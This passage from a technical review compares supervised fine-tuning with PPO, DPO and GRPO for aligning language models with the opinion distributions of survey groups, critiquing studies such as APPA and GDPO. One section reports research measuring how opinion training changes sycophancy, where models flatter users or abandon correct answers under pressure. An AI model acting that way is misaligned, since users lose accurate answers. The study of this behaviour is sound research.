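A written sequence of 30 answers fell in between, with an error of 0.278. Some of that error is unavoidable, because 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. Estimating a distribution by asking a question repeatedly introduces the same noise, so an accurate estimate needs either many more samples or the letter probabilities themselves.

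Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but *Speak vs. Know* reports the same gap in three more recent open models. When the prompt named a country, the most likely answer in the written percentages differed from the most likely letter on 37% of World Values Survey questions. The written percentages had better Wasserstein scores, at 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80. Both methods' top answers were about equally close to the survey's, so the advantage came from how the percentages were spread across the answers. The letter probabilities were too concentrated, while the written percentages were slightly flatter than real opinion.

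Liu and colleagues used only written percentages in their 2025 study of global opinion, but their newer paper proposes a weighted blend of the two distributions. Across six models, the blend's top answer matched the model's most likely letter 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for written percentages alone, but the distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. However, the model never writes the blend or answers according to it. Scoring the two distributions separately is more useful for comparing training methods, because it shows which kind of output the training changed.

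SubPOP's training acts on letter probabilities and *APPA*'s reward acts on written percentages, so scoring both models on only one kind of output would disadvantage the model trained on the other kind. Both models also need the same sampling temperature.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between SFT and reward-based training should give both methods the same targets and the same information about the group, because a difference in either could hide the effect of the algorithm. If the reward uses every group's distribution, the SFT targets should too, and if the reward-based model's prompt doesn't name a group, the SFT model's prompt shouldn't either.

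Both methods should also start from the same checkpoint and have similar training budgets. Srewa and colleagues' baseline gets one pass through the GlobalOpinionQA training data, and their reward-based model adds five epochs of PPO after that pass. A second baseline that used the extra budget for more SFT would show how much of the gain comes from longer training.

Test questions should be new to both models. If only some pairs of a group and a question are held back, a model could have learned from a similar group's answers to the same question. Zhao and colleagues split the questions before doing anything with the groups, with 1,065 for training and 265 for testing. Suh and colleagues also looked for reworded duplicates by comparing numerical representations of the questions' meaning, and checked the most similar pairs by hand.

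The evaluator should differ from the reward. *APPA* uses the prediction model's estimates both as the reward's targets during training and as the correct answers in the test. Suppose the prediction model wrongly estimates Z's answers at 20/30/50, when the true split is 10/20/70. A model that copies the mistake gets a perfect Wasserstein score, while one that gives the true split gets 0.85. PPO would therefore score higher for learning the prediction model's errors. Testing against actual survey answers, where the group has them, avoids this. Reporting a score that neither method trained on also helps.

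*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) uses such a design to compare GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on those. Chaudhry trained the same 4-billion-parameter model both ways on the same counting problems, with the same program checking the answers. In two of the three pairs of runs, both methods also had the same 19,200 sampled answers to work with. Chaudhry searched over 27 training runs for good settings for the fine-tuning baseline but used an existing recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of the baseline couldn't explain a GRPO win. Each set-up ran with three random seeds and was tested on 300 new problems. Before training, Chaudhry recorded the predictions and the results that would refute them.

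A difference counted only if it was more than twice the spread between seeds and was in the same direction on a second, harder test. This rule may still be too lenient, because the fine-tuning seeds all used the same sampled answers, which understates their variation. Re-running a test on another machine also changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

The comparisons were not fully matched. GRPO learned from wrong answers as well as right ones, the methods took different numbers of training steps, and in the third pair GRPO had 19,200 samples while fine-tuning had 14,016. Chaudhry added the two matched comparisons only after seeing the test results. GRPO outperformed fine-tuning in all three comparisons, but counting problems have one correct answer, so this is no reason to expect the same result on surveys.

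Chaudhry's control runs would be worth copying in survey research. One rewarded the model only for answering in the right format, yet average accuracy over eight sampled answers still rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. *APPA*'s reward also includes a format score, with a weight of 15%. A PPO run on that score alone would show how much of the improvement comes from learning to write a valid list of percentages.

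## Fine-tuning on one majority answer against PPO on group rewards

In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B) on the pooled majority label, then continued training them with PPO on rewards from every group. The worst-served group usually did better after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone, which *APPA* attributes to the group rewards. But the PPO stage also used different targets and added more training, and some results favour supervised fine-tuning.

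### A predictor in place of the survey

The prediction model behind *APPA*'s rewards comes from *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), which adapted it from a similar model in Zhao and colleagues' Group Preference Optimization. That earlier model reads some of a group's answers and predicts the rest, and it was trained with all the groups' data in one place. *PluralLLM* instead uses federated learning, in which each group trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back for another round.

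Srewa and colleagues trained the predictor on 60% of the countries in their Pew sample and tested it on the other 40%, averaging over four random seeds. Its alignment score on the new countries was about 4% higher than the centrally trained version's, and the two versions' scores were about equally consistent across countries. They also report that it converged 46% faster, in 634 rounds compared with 1,180 epochs for the centrally trained version. But every group trains for six epochs in each round, or about 3,800 epochs per group in total, so the saving is in communication with the server, not computation.

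*APPA* uses two of these predictors, one for GlobalOpinionQA and one for OpinionQA, and keeps them fixed. For each question, the predictor takes a few of a group's real answers and outputs a distribution over the options. Each group scores the language model's list of percentages or ranking against the distribution predicted for that group, and the server combines the scores into the reward for PPO.

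### The adaptive weights

Srewa and colleagues compare three ways of combining the rewards: the plain average, the minimum, and an adaptive rule that gives APPA its name (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment). The adaptive rule keeps a running average h of each group's past rewards and turns it into a weight:

α = exp((1 − h)/0.1) / (the sum of the same term over all groups)

If the running averages for groups X, Y and Z are 0.89, 0.82 and 0.57 (the Wasserstein scores of the population mixture), their weights are 0.04, 0.07 and 0.89, so Z dominates the next update. The server multiplies each reward by its group's weight, exponentiates the products, and takes the logarithm of their average. Because the weights add up to one, the result behaves much like a weighted average. As Z catches up, its weight falls. Once the fairness index reaches 0.99, the server switches to the plain average.

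The rule first appeared in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), a study of Gemma-2-2B on GlobalOpinionQA. In that version, the rule switched to the plain average at an index of 0.9. After supervised fine-tuning, the index was already 0.98 by Wasserstein distance and 0.97 by cosine similarity, so with those rewards the adaptive rule was probably a plain average almost from the start. Consistent with this, the worst-served country's Kendall score, a measure of rank agreement, was 0.21 under both rules with the Wasserstein reward and 0.19 under both with the cosine reward.

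With the Borda reward for rankings, the index started at 0.87, so the adaptive weights did take effect. The worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.47 under the plain average. The text of the 2025 study reports that the adaptive rule had the highest minimum, 0.61, but in the results table 0.61 is that rule's average.

It is also unclear what the rule names in that study mean for some rewards. As printed, the Wasserstein and KL rewards are distances, so zero means a perfect match. Srewa and colleagues don't say where they reverse the sign, and without a reversal, "minimum" could refer to the best-served country. With the KL reward, the rule labelled "maximum" left the worst-served country at a Wasserstein distance of 0.05, smaller than under any other rule. *APPA* avoids the problem by subtracting the distances from one.

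### Scores for the worst-served group

The table gives the minimum alignment scores in *APPA*, with the best in each row in bold. The percentage tasks use the Jensen–Shannon score on GlobalOpinionQA and the Wasserstein score on OpinionQA, and the ranking tasks use the Borda score.

| Task and model | Untrained | SFT | PPO, average | PPO, minimum | PPO, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA percentages, Gemma | 0.672 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | **0.843** |
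| GlobalOpinionQA percentages, Llama | 0.659 | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | **0.834** |
| GlobalOpinionQA percentages, Qwen | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | **0.809** |
| OpinionQA percentages, Gemma | 0.658 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.828 | **0.842** |
| OpinionQA percentages, Llama | 0.561 | 0.601 | 0.824 | 0.811 | **0.841** |
| GlobalOpinionQA rankings, Gemma | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | **0.461** |
| GlobalOpinionQA rankings, Llama | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | **0.487** |
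| GlobalOpinionQA rankings, Qwen | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | **0.429** |
| OpinionQA rankings, Gemma | 0.255 | **0.318** | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| OpinionQA rankings, Llama | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.270 | **0.294** | 0.285 |
| OpinionQA rankings, Qwen | 0.218 | **0.239** | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

PPO's clearest success is on the OpinionQA percentages. The score for Llama's worst-served group rose from 0.601 after SFT to at least 0.811 under every rule. The gap between the average group and the worst-served one also shrank, from 0.121 to 0.031 with adaptive weights, and Gemma's gap shrank by about as much. For Qwen, the minimum rule had the best average, at 0.823 against 0.780 for the adaptive rule. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size.

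On the GlobalOpinionQA percentages, the adaptive rule also gave the worst-served country its best score for all three models. But for Gemma and Llama, most of the improvement came from SFT on the pooled majority label, before PPO. Gemma's worst-served country gained 0.107 from SFT and another 0.064 from PPO, so SFT supplied 63% of the total gain. For Llama, it supplied 70%. If the majority label had mainly served the majority at the expense of everyone else, the worst-served country should have improved little or got worse.

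PPO also left the worst-served country further behind the average than SFT had, for all three models under all three rules. Gemma's gap was 0.007 after SFT, 0.018 after PPO with adaptive weights and 0.027 after PPO with the plain average. Except with Qwen under the plain average, every country could still be better off because the whole range of scores moved up, but the country at the bottom gained less.

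Better formatting doesn't explain PPO's gains on these percentages, although the reward included a format score. Gemma's format score rose only from 0.958 after SFT to 0.963 after PPO with adaptive weights, and Qwen's fell from 0.933 to 0.896.

The ranking results are much more mixed. The abstract of *APPA* reports an improvement of "up to 28%" over average aggregation for the worst-served group. That figure matches Gemma's rankings on GlobalOpinionQA, where the lowest group score was 0.359 with the plain average and 0.461 with adaptive weights. But the untrained model scored 0.434. Most of the 28% difference therefore exists because training with the plain average lowered the score, and adaptive weights improved on the untrained model by only 6%.

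For Llama on the same task, two of the three PPO rules did worse than SFT. On the OpinionQA rankings, the worst-served group scored higher with SFT than with any PPO rule for both Gemma and Qwen. The margins are only 0.003 and 0.002, and the table in *APPA* gives one figure per set-up with no spread across training runs, so this doesn't show that SFT is better. But PPO raised the average without measurably helping the worst-served groups. With adaptive weights, Qwen's average rose from 0.366 to 0.450, while the score for its worst-served group went from 0.239 to 0.230.

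### Gemma's fall in the rankings

Srewa and colleagues say majority labels misalign the rankings of minority groups, and they attribute the fall in Gemma's minimum score after SFT, from 0.434 to 0.329, to this. But Gemma's average fell further, by 0.122, so the typical country lost more than the worst-served one. Llama and Qwen were trained on the same kind of label, and their worst-served countries gained 0.099 and 0.074. *APPA* cites Santurkar and colleagues in support, but Santurkar's group tested existing models and didn't train any on majority labels.

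The target itself may be the problem, because a majority label specifies only the first place in a ranking. With four options, the other three places account for six of the Borda score's ten points. A model that always puts a country's favourite first and orders the rest at random scores 0.60 on average, compared with 0.25 for a completely random ranking. If SFT taught Gemma an arbitrary order for the lower places, its score could have fallen for every country, however well the label represented each one.

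Llama's gain from SFT may also come partly from better formatting. The format score for rankings is the share of option letters that the model lists validly, and SFT raised it from 0.771 to 0.934. Dividing the average Borda score by the format score gives 0.47 before SFT and 0.49 after, so Llama seems to have learned mostly to write complete rankings.

### From one label to a list of percentages

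As with the rankings, *APPA* doesn't explain how the pooled label becomes a list of percentages. It says only that the loss covers the tokens of the "probability vector or ranked ordering". In the 2025 study, Srewa and colleagues describe the baseline as "trained on population-averaged preferences", which could mean the mean of the countries' distributions. Both papers use the same base model and dataset, so they may have changed the target between papers or described the same target in two ways.

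The scores can't show whether the model wrote 100% for the pooled answer and zero for the rest. If it did, its Jensen–Shannon score for a country would depend only on the share of people there who chose that answer. To reach Gemma's average of 0.786, that share would have to be around 63% with base-2 logarithms or half with natural logarithms. Both are plausible for a popular answer, and early stopping would make this even harder to tell.

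Yet the choice of target strongly affects the comparison. In the running example, the list 100/0/0 scores 0.76 for X, 0.39 for Y and 0.24 for Z with base-2 logarithms. The equal-weight mixture, 30/33/37, scores 0.90, 0.98 and 0.91. Switching to the mixture therefore raises the lowest score from 0.24 to 0.90 without reinforcement learning. The effect on real questions would be smaller, because the groups in the example disagree sharply and a small model won't learn the mixture perfectly. But *APPA* reports a total gain of only 0.05 to 0.09 from SFT to adaptive PPO on the GlobalOpinionQA percentages.

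*APPA* reports no distributional SFT baseline, which would have tested this directly. With the data already available, the server could have averaged the predicted distributions for each question and fine-tuned the model on those averages. This would have given SFT the same information about disagreement that the average reward gives PPO.

### More training, and weights that barely differ

SFT in *APPA* also looks undertrained. Qwen's average on the GlobalOpinionQA percentages was 0.730 both before and after SFT, so comparing PPO with SFT there amounts to comparing PPO with the untrained model. If the training set had one example for each of 80% of the 2,554 questions, one epoch in batches of 16 would be only about 128 updates. SFT's learning rate was a tenth of the 2025 study's and half of PPO's, and PPO then trained for five more epochs.

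Gemma's SFT baseline had higher ranking scores in 2025, at 0.50 on average and 0.41 for the worst-served country, than in *APPA*, where they were 0.339 and 0.329. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the prompts and questions may differ, as the 2025 prompt always has exactly four options. Still, the 0.08 gap between the two SFT minimums is larger than the 0.03 to 0.06 that PPO with the Borda reward added to the minimum in 2025.

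PPO doesn't appear to have finished training either. The average rule's alignment reward is the same quantity as the average score in the test, so a model fully trained on that reward should be hard to beat on that score. Yet on the GlobalOpinionQA percentages, the adaptive rule beat the average rule by 0.022 for Gemma and Llama and by 0.098 for Qwen. Qwen's average-reward run ended slightly below the SFT model it started from, at 0.726. The adaptive rule might generalise better to new questions, but poor optimisation or variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

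The adaptive weights can't easily explain the difference, because the countries' scores are close together. After SFT, Gemma's worst-served country was only 0.007 below the average. If the running averages had the same gap, that country's weight would be exp(0.007/0.1), or 1.07 times that of an average country. Even the 0.027 gap at the end of average-reward training gives a factor of only 1.31. On OpinionQA, the gap after SFT was 0.121, which gives a factor of about 3.4, so adaptive weighting should help more there. Yet its lead over the plain average for Gemma's worst-served group was 0.019 on OpinionQA, compared with 0.031 on the country data. Running averages from small batches may vary more than the final scores do, which would make the weights less equal. Running each rule with several seeds would show whether the weights made any difference.

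### Predictions as the correct answers

The predictor also supplies the correct answers in the test, so *APPA* may credit PPO for learning the predictor's errors. SFT could not have learned those errors if its labels came from the survey. The size of PPO's advantage depends on the predictor's accuracy, and the 4% improvement over centralised training is only a relative measure of that accuracy.

Wu and Bodhwani classify a study as evidence of distributional pluralism only if it compares a model with the response frequencies observed among people. The scores in *APPA* measure agreement with a model that predicts people's responses. They would still support a conclusion of distributional pluralism if that predictor were very accurate for the worst-served groups, but errors for those groups are the most likely to change the result.

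### One answer for every group

The prompt in *APPA* doesn't specify a group, so the model gives Greeks and Swedes the same answer about Germany's influence in the EU, no matter how much it is trained. PPO can only find a better compromise between the two groups.

The gains by country look more like a general improvement than protection for minorities. *APPA* plots eight countries for Gemma, including Nigeria, Egypt, Germany and the United States. Adaptive PPO raised the scores for all eight by 0.19 to 0.21 over the untrained model. A model that had only learned what survey percentages usually look like would show the same pattern.

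The plots also leave out the worst-served groups. All eight plotted countries ended at 0.88 to 0.89, above the average of 0.861 and the minimum of 0.843 across all countries. On OpinionQA, the lowest of the eight plotted groups was men, at 0.88, which is also above the average of 0.872. The results tables don't identify the worst-served group, so readers can't tell whether it is small.

Group size plays little part in the experiment. The average rule gives a country of five million people the same weight as one of a billion, and *APPA* doesn't vary any group's share of the data. The effect of equal weights also depends on how the dataset groups people. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody's views change. Duplicate entries for India in GlobalOpinionQA would increase its influence in this way if nobody removed them.

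A comparison can avoid many of these difficulties by training separately on each group's data. In their sycophancy study, Zhao and colleagues trained one set of added weights per group with SFT and another with DPO, using the same data for both methods.

### An unexplained pattern in the fairness index

The fairness index supplies much of the case for PPO in *APPA*, and on the GlobalOpinionQA percentages its values are strangely regular:

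| Model | Untrained | SFT | PPO, average | PPO, minimum | PPO, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.9389 | 0.9399 | 0.9695 | 0.9995 | 0.9994 |
| Llama | 0.9389 | 0.9391 | 0.9694 | 0.9994 | 0.9995 |
| Qwen | 0.9392 | 0.9394 | 0.9693 | 0.9993 | 0.9996 |

The three untrained models come from different companies and have average scores from 0.664 to 0.730, but their indices agree to within 0.0003. The minimum rule then beats the average rule by exactly 0.0300 for each model. On the OpinionQA percentages, the difference is again about 0.030 for Gemma and Llama. The ranking results show no such pattern.

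An index near 0.999 is plausible. The equal-weight mixture in the running example has an index of 0.999 because it is a reasonable compromise for all three groups, while the list 100/0/0 has an index of 0.82. The average rule's index of 0.969 is harder to explain, because Gemma's average and minimum scores under that rule (0.839 and 0.812) were almost the same as under the minimum rule (0.834 and 0.808). Models with similar group averages can have different indexes when the index is averaged over questions, but that doesn't explain why the same difference appears in every model.

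Srewa and colleagues don't explain the pattern. It may come from their cap of 10 on the coefficient of variation, which sets a floor of about 0.01 for a question's index. If 6% of questions were at the floor and the rest were close to 1, the average would be about 0.94, and with 3% at the floor it would be about 0.97. But they say the cap affects only a small fraction of questions early in training, and it isn't clear why that fraction would depend on the aggregation rule but not on the model. Publishing the index for each question would show where the steps come from.

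## Fine-tuning on each group's own answers against DPO and reinforcement learning

*APPA* trained SFT on a pooled majority label that left out individual groups' views. Other studies train SFT on the answers of the group the model should represent, which makes it a much stronger baseline. DPO still picks a group's most common answer more often, but it reproduces the spread of answers within a group less accurately than SFT does. Comparisons between SFT and GRPO have mixed results, and the two methods rarely used the same data or settings.

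### Survey questions rewritten as conversations

The most closely matched comparison is the sycophancy study by Zhao and colleagues. They wanted to train on ordinary chat replies instead of lettered answers, so they had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, rewrite OpinionQA questions as messages a user might send. A question about whether gun laws should be stricter might become a message asking what the assistant thinks of current gun laws. The same model then wrote replies of two to five sentences arguing for each answer option. They then prompted a model to sort the replies into stances, refusals and hedges, and kept only the stances, which left 1,330 questions.

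The 13 groups divide Americans by party, gender, education, income or marital status. Each training pair has a chosen reply arguing for the group's modal answer and a rejected reply arguing for any other answer. Each group got 30 pairs per question. The researchers dropped training questions on which all the groups in a category had the same modal answer, leaving 28,170 pairs for each party and 13,500 for each gender.

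SFT used only the chosen replies, and DPO used both replies in each pair. Both methods started from the same four chat models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters each, and made one pass through the data. Each group had its own set of added weights, so the prompt didn't need to name the group. For each test question, the researchers counted as the model's answer the option whose replies had the highest average log probability per token under that model.

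On test questions where the groups' modal answers differ, the results were:

| Method | Model for the group picks its modal answer | Model for another group picks that answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The gap between the columns is 7.4 percentage points for SFT and 12.7 for DPO. A little over half of DPO's advantage comes from picking the right group's answer more often, and the rest from picking other groups' answers less often. (The paper's appendix says that SFT left the rate in the second column at or below the untrained level, but its own table shows a rise of 1.2 points.)

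The prompt in the second row told the model that the user belonged to the group. It didn't ask the model to answer as a member, so this row is a weak test of naming the group in the prompt.

Across all test questions, including those on which groups agree, the average match with a group's modal answer was 39.8% before training, 44.7% after SFT and 47.1% after DPO. SFT achieved about two-thirds of DPO's improvement. DPO scored higher in 42 of the 52 combinations of model and group, SFT scored higher in eight, and two were ties.

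### Why rejected replies help

When a model chooses between lettered options, raising the probability of one letter lowers that of the others. When it writes a reply, the added probability can come from any other possible text, so supervised fine-tuning can make the chosen reply more likely without making the rejected one less likely. It may even make both more likely, because the same model wrote them on the same topic and in the same confident style.

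Suppose a model gives the chosen reply an average log probability of −2.0 per token and the rejected reply −1.8. SFT raises the first by 0.5, to −1.5, and the second by 0.4, to −1.4, because most of what the model learned was style. The SFT loss has fallen, but the model still gives the rejected reply a higher average log probability.

DPO's loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β(Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected))

where each Δ is the change in a reply's total log probability since the start of training and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both replies become more likely by the same amount, the loss stays the same. The model can lower it only by learning what separates the two replies, which is mostly the opinion. The test also compares options with one another, so DPO's training objective is closer to the test score than SFT's.

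This would also explain why DPO models picked other groups' answers less often than the untrained models did. If Democrats and Republicans disagree on a question with two options, every rejected reply for one party supports the other party's most common answer.

Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation. A developer could test it by giving SFT the rejected replies too. They would convert the scores of the replies for all the options into probabilities that add up to one, then apply the usual cross-entropy loss to the group's most common answer. If this version of SFT matched DPO, the additional replies would account for DPO's lead.

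SFT's learning rate was also twice as high as DPO's. The researchers trained each model only once, so it isn't clear how much of the 2.4-point difference in average match could come from random variation between runs. DPO led on average for all four starting models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Unequal gains between groups

Both methods helped some groups much more than others. Averaging the scores that Zhao and colleagues report for the four models gives these matches with each group's modal answer:

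| Group | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 39.1% | 41.7% |
| Women | 39.0% | 47.7% | 48.2% |
| Men | 40.8% | 41.6% | 43.6% |
| Never married | 40.3% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 44.3% | 44.9% |

Neither DPO nor SFT was consistently fairer. DPO doubled the gap between Democrats and Republicans from 5.6 to 11.7 points, while SFT widened it to only about 7. SFT produced the larger gender gap, adding 8.7 points for women and 0.8 for men, compared with 9.2 and 2.8 for DPO.

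Zhao and colleagues resampled the test questions 1,000 times to check whether the choice of questions explained DPO's unequal gains. The differences between the parties, between women and men, and between never-married and married people remained clear. The differences by education and income could be due to chance.

The amount of training data can't explain the differences, because the groups within a category had the same number of pairs. Group size is also an unlikely cause, since women and men each make up about half the population. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chat models may already lean left and so adapt more easily to Democrats, but they don't test this.

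None of these scores show whether a model preserves minority answers, and neither method could have trained a model to do so, because every training pair favours the group's modal answer.

### Side effects on sycophancy

Zhao and colleagues tested whether training a model on a group's opinions changed its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They used prompts that didn't mention the group.

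In one test, the user asked a factual question and either suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. Compared with the same questions without a hint, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points for SFT and 5.1 for DPO across the four starting models. Much of the difference came from OLMo-3-7B, where accuracy fell by 11.9 points for SFT and 4.2 for DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT did slightly better than DPO.

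Results also varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. On Qwen2.5-7B, the SFT model for people who had never married lost 17.4 points, while the one for people with a high school education or less gained 4.0. DPO's losses on the same starting model ranged only from 3.1 to 8.1 points.

In another test, the user asked the model whether it was sure of its first answer. SFT models changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.7% of questions, and DPO models on 12.2%. Llama was again an exception, with 18.2% for SFT and 23.3% for DPO.

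A third test used 200 Reddit posts by people who other users said had behaved badly. DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, rated the replies from 1 to 5 on how much they hedged, how much they affirmed the poster and how fully they accepted the poster's version of events. SFT reduced hedging in all 52 models, to an average of 1.9, compared with 3.3 for DPO. This is probably because the researchers had asked for training replies that commit to a view. In DPO, both the chosen and rejected replies had that style, so comparing them did little to teach it. This fits the explanation for DPO's advantage on opinions, though less hedging isn't necessarily worse for the user.

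Some of the opinions also carried over. In one post, an employee had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, then got into a dispute over his lunch break. A DPO model trained on Democrats' answers blamed the employer, while one trained on Republicans' answers defended workplace policies. The most similar training question was about whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family, and the two parties' most common answers were opposite. Zhao and colleagues caution that this similarity doesn't prove the question caused the replies.

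### An early test with few answers per group

Comparing a new method with SFT on each group's own answers goes back at least to *Group Preference Optimization*, by Zhao, Dang and Grover. Despite its name, the method uses a small prediction model rather than reinforcement learning. *APPA* later used the same kind of model for its rewards.

Zhao, Dang and Grover report that their predictor matched groups more closely than a separate SFT copy of the model for each group did. However, each SFT copy saw only a handful of questions from one group, while the predictor had also learned from other groups. The result supports sharing information between groups when data are scarce, but it doesn't compare SFT with a reward-based algorithm.

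Their baselines also included in-context fine-tuning, which is SFT with some of the group's answers in the prompt as examples. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested a version of it on GlobalOpinionQA in *No Preference Left Behind*, and it did about as well as ordinary SFT.

### DPO and the spread of answers within a country

Yao and colleagues also tested whether DPO can reproduce disagreement within a group. They trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, using questions that GPT-3.5 had rephrased as conversation. Each model first writes an opinion, such as "Very bad job", and then a reply that expresses it. Opinions appear in the training data in the same proportions as in the survey, so SFT trains each model on minority answers as well as the most common one.

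For DPO, the chosen replies follow the survey proportions and the rejected opinions are random. The proposed alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), trains the opinion and the reply separately. It compares the model's probabilities for the opinions directly with the survey shares, then uses DPO to make the reply fit whichever opinion the model has written.

The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's opinions and the country's answers. Lower is better.

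| Model and country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO left the model further from the survey data than SFT did in every case. DPO started from the SFT model, so the additional training undid some of what the model had learned. On Pythia, DPO more than doubled the distance.

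Yao and colleagues argue that conflicting pairs cancel each other out. If A is preferred to C in one pair and C to A in another, their effects on the model partly offset. Cancellation alone would leave the model near its starting point, so it doesn't explain why DPO made the match worse.

The formula for the optimum with a KL penalty explains this more fully. Take a group whose answers split 60/30/10 between A, B and C. With pairs built this way, A beats C in six of every seven comparisons. If DPO fits these rates exactly, it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a perfect reward. When β is 1, that optimum weights the model's starting probabilities by the survey shares, so a model that has already learned 60/30/10 moves to 78/20/2. When β is 0.1, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the model gives A more than 99.9% of the time.

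Yao and colleagues also show that DPO's reward margin, the implied reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one, became more negative for minority opinions during training. This is weaker evidence of failure than the growing distance from the survey, because even a DPO model that fits the comparisons perfectly can have a negative margin. In the example, such a model's margin is −ln 6, or about −1.8, for a pair with C chosen over A, because most comparisons go the other way.

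Starting DPO from an evenly split model, with β set to 1, would avoid the double counting. Yao and colleagues trained such a model as a baseline, but they started their DPO runs from the ordinary SFT model.

GDPO matches survey shares better mainly because of its supervised part, which compares the model's answers with those shares. When Yao and colleagues trained on each part separately, the supervised part greatly reduced the distance from the survey shares, while the preference part reduced it only a little. GDPO's result therefore supports distributional SFT more than it counts against SFT in general.

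It is less clear why ordinary SFT did worse than GDPO even when both learned from the survey proportions. SubPOP found almost no difference between training on exact shares and training on many repeated answers. One possible reason is that the opinion takes up only a few tokens of each training text, so it has little influence on the total SFT loss, while GDPO has a separate loss for it. Another is that GDPO continues training from the SFT model. A longer SFT run with more weight on the opinion would test both explanations.

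Pythia had about 377 US training examples per survey question, while GPT-2 Large had only about 31. This may explain much of the difference between the two models, so Pythia's smaller distances can't be attributed to its size alone.

The preference part does seem to improve the replies. According to GPT-4o, GPT-2 Large's replies on US questions expressed the opinion it had just written 40% of the time after SFT, 44% after DPO and 63% after GDPO.

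### Training judges to write a probability

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO for training language-model judges to write the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second of two responses. Such judges usually just pick the better response. The labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, answering as randomly selected personas, so they represent one simulated population rather than real survey groups.

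The SFT judges learned from 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. If seven personas preferred the second response, the target was 0.7. The GRPO judges learned from 50,000 prompts with one label each, and their main reward was based on the Brier score:

1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the judge writes, and y is 1 if the persona preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p equals the share of people who prefer the second response. If that share is 70%, writing 0.7 earns an average of 0.79 and writing 1.0 earns 0.70. Because the judge writes out a probability, the collapse that Gao and colleagues found with single-letter answers doesn't arise.

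The original version of GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which can still undermine the Brier reward. Without this step, a judge that writes 0.9 in the example gets a weak push upwards from the 70% of labels that favour the second response and a strong push downwards from the other 30%. These pushes balance when the estimate is 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push about equally strong, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the estimate drifts towards 1.

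The table gives the mean squared error against the share of ten labels on new prompts:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, written probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| SFT | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| SFT with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| GRPO, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| GRPO, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

GRPO with the Brier reward had the lowest error for both models, 21% below the better SFT version on Gemma and 14% below it on Qwen. The reward mattered about as much as the algorithm, since GRPO with a logarithmic reward did worse than both SFT versions on Qwen.

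Li and colleagues write that fine-tuning consistently beat the simpler methods, but on Gemma, temperature scaling had a lower error than either SFT version. Temperature scaling leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a single fitted number to adjust how concentrated the probabilities for the two answers are.

The two methods used the same number of labels, but GRPO was trained on ten times as many prompts. Li and colleagues credit the variety of prompts, so the result is more useful for deciding how to spend an annotation budget than for ranking the algorithms. Running GRPO on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each would separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of prompt variety.

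Supervised fine-tuning on the 50,000 single labels would require a loss on the probabilities of the two answers, because training the judge to copy the text "0" or "1" wouldn't teach it to write "0.7".

### Sampling from a distribution in the prompt

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studies the gap between stated and sampled distributions, using prompts that describe a distribution and ask the model for one random draw. When the prompt gave a coin a 0.5% chance of landing heads, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. After GRPO training, that probability was 4.1%.

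The reward for each sample is the matching reward that Gao and colleagues studied, with double the penalty for repeated answers. Arabi and colleagues also used 64 samples per prompt and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Under their theory, the best distribution for a 60/30/10 target is within half a percentage point of the target for every option.

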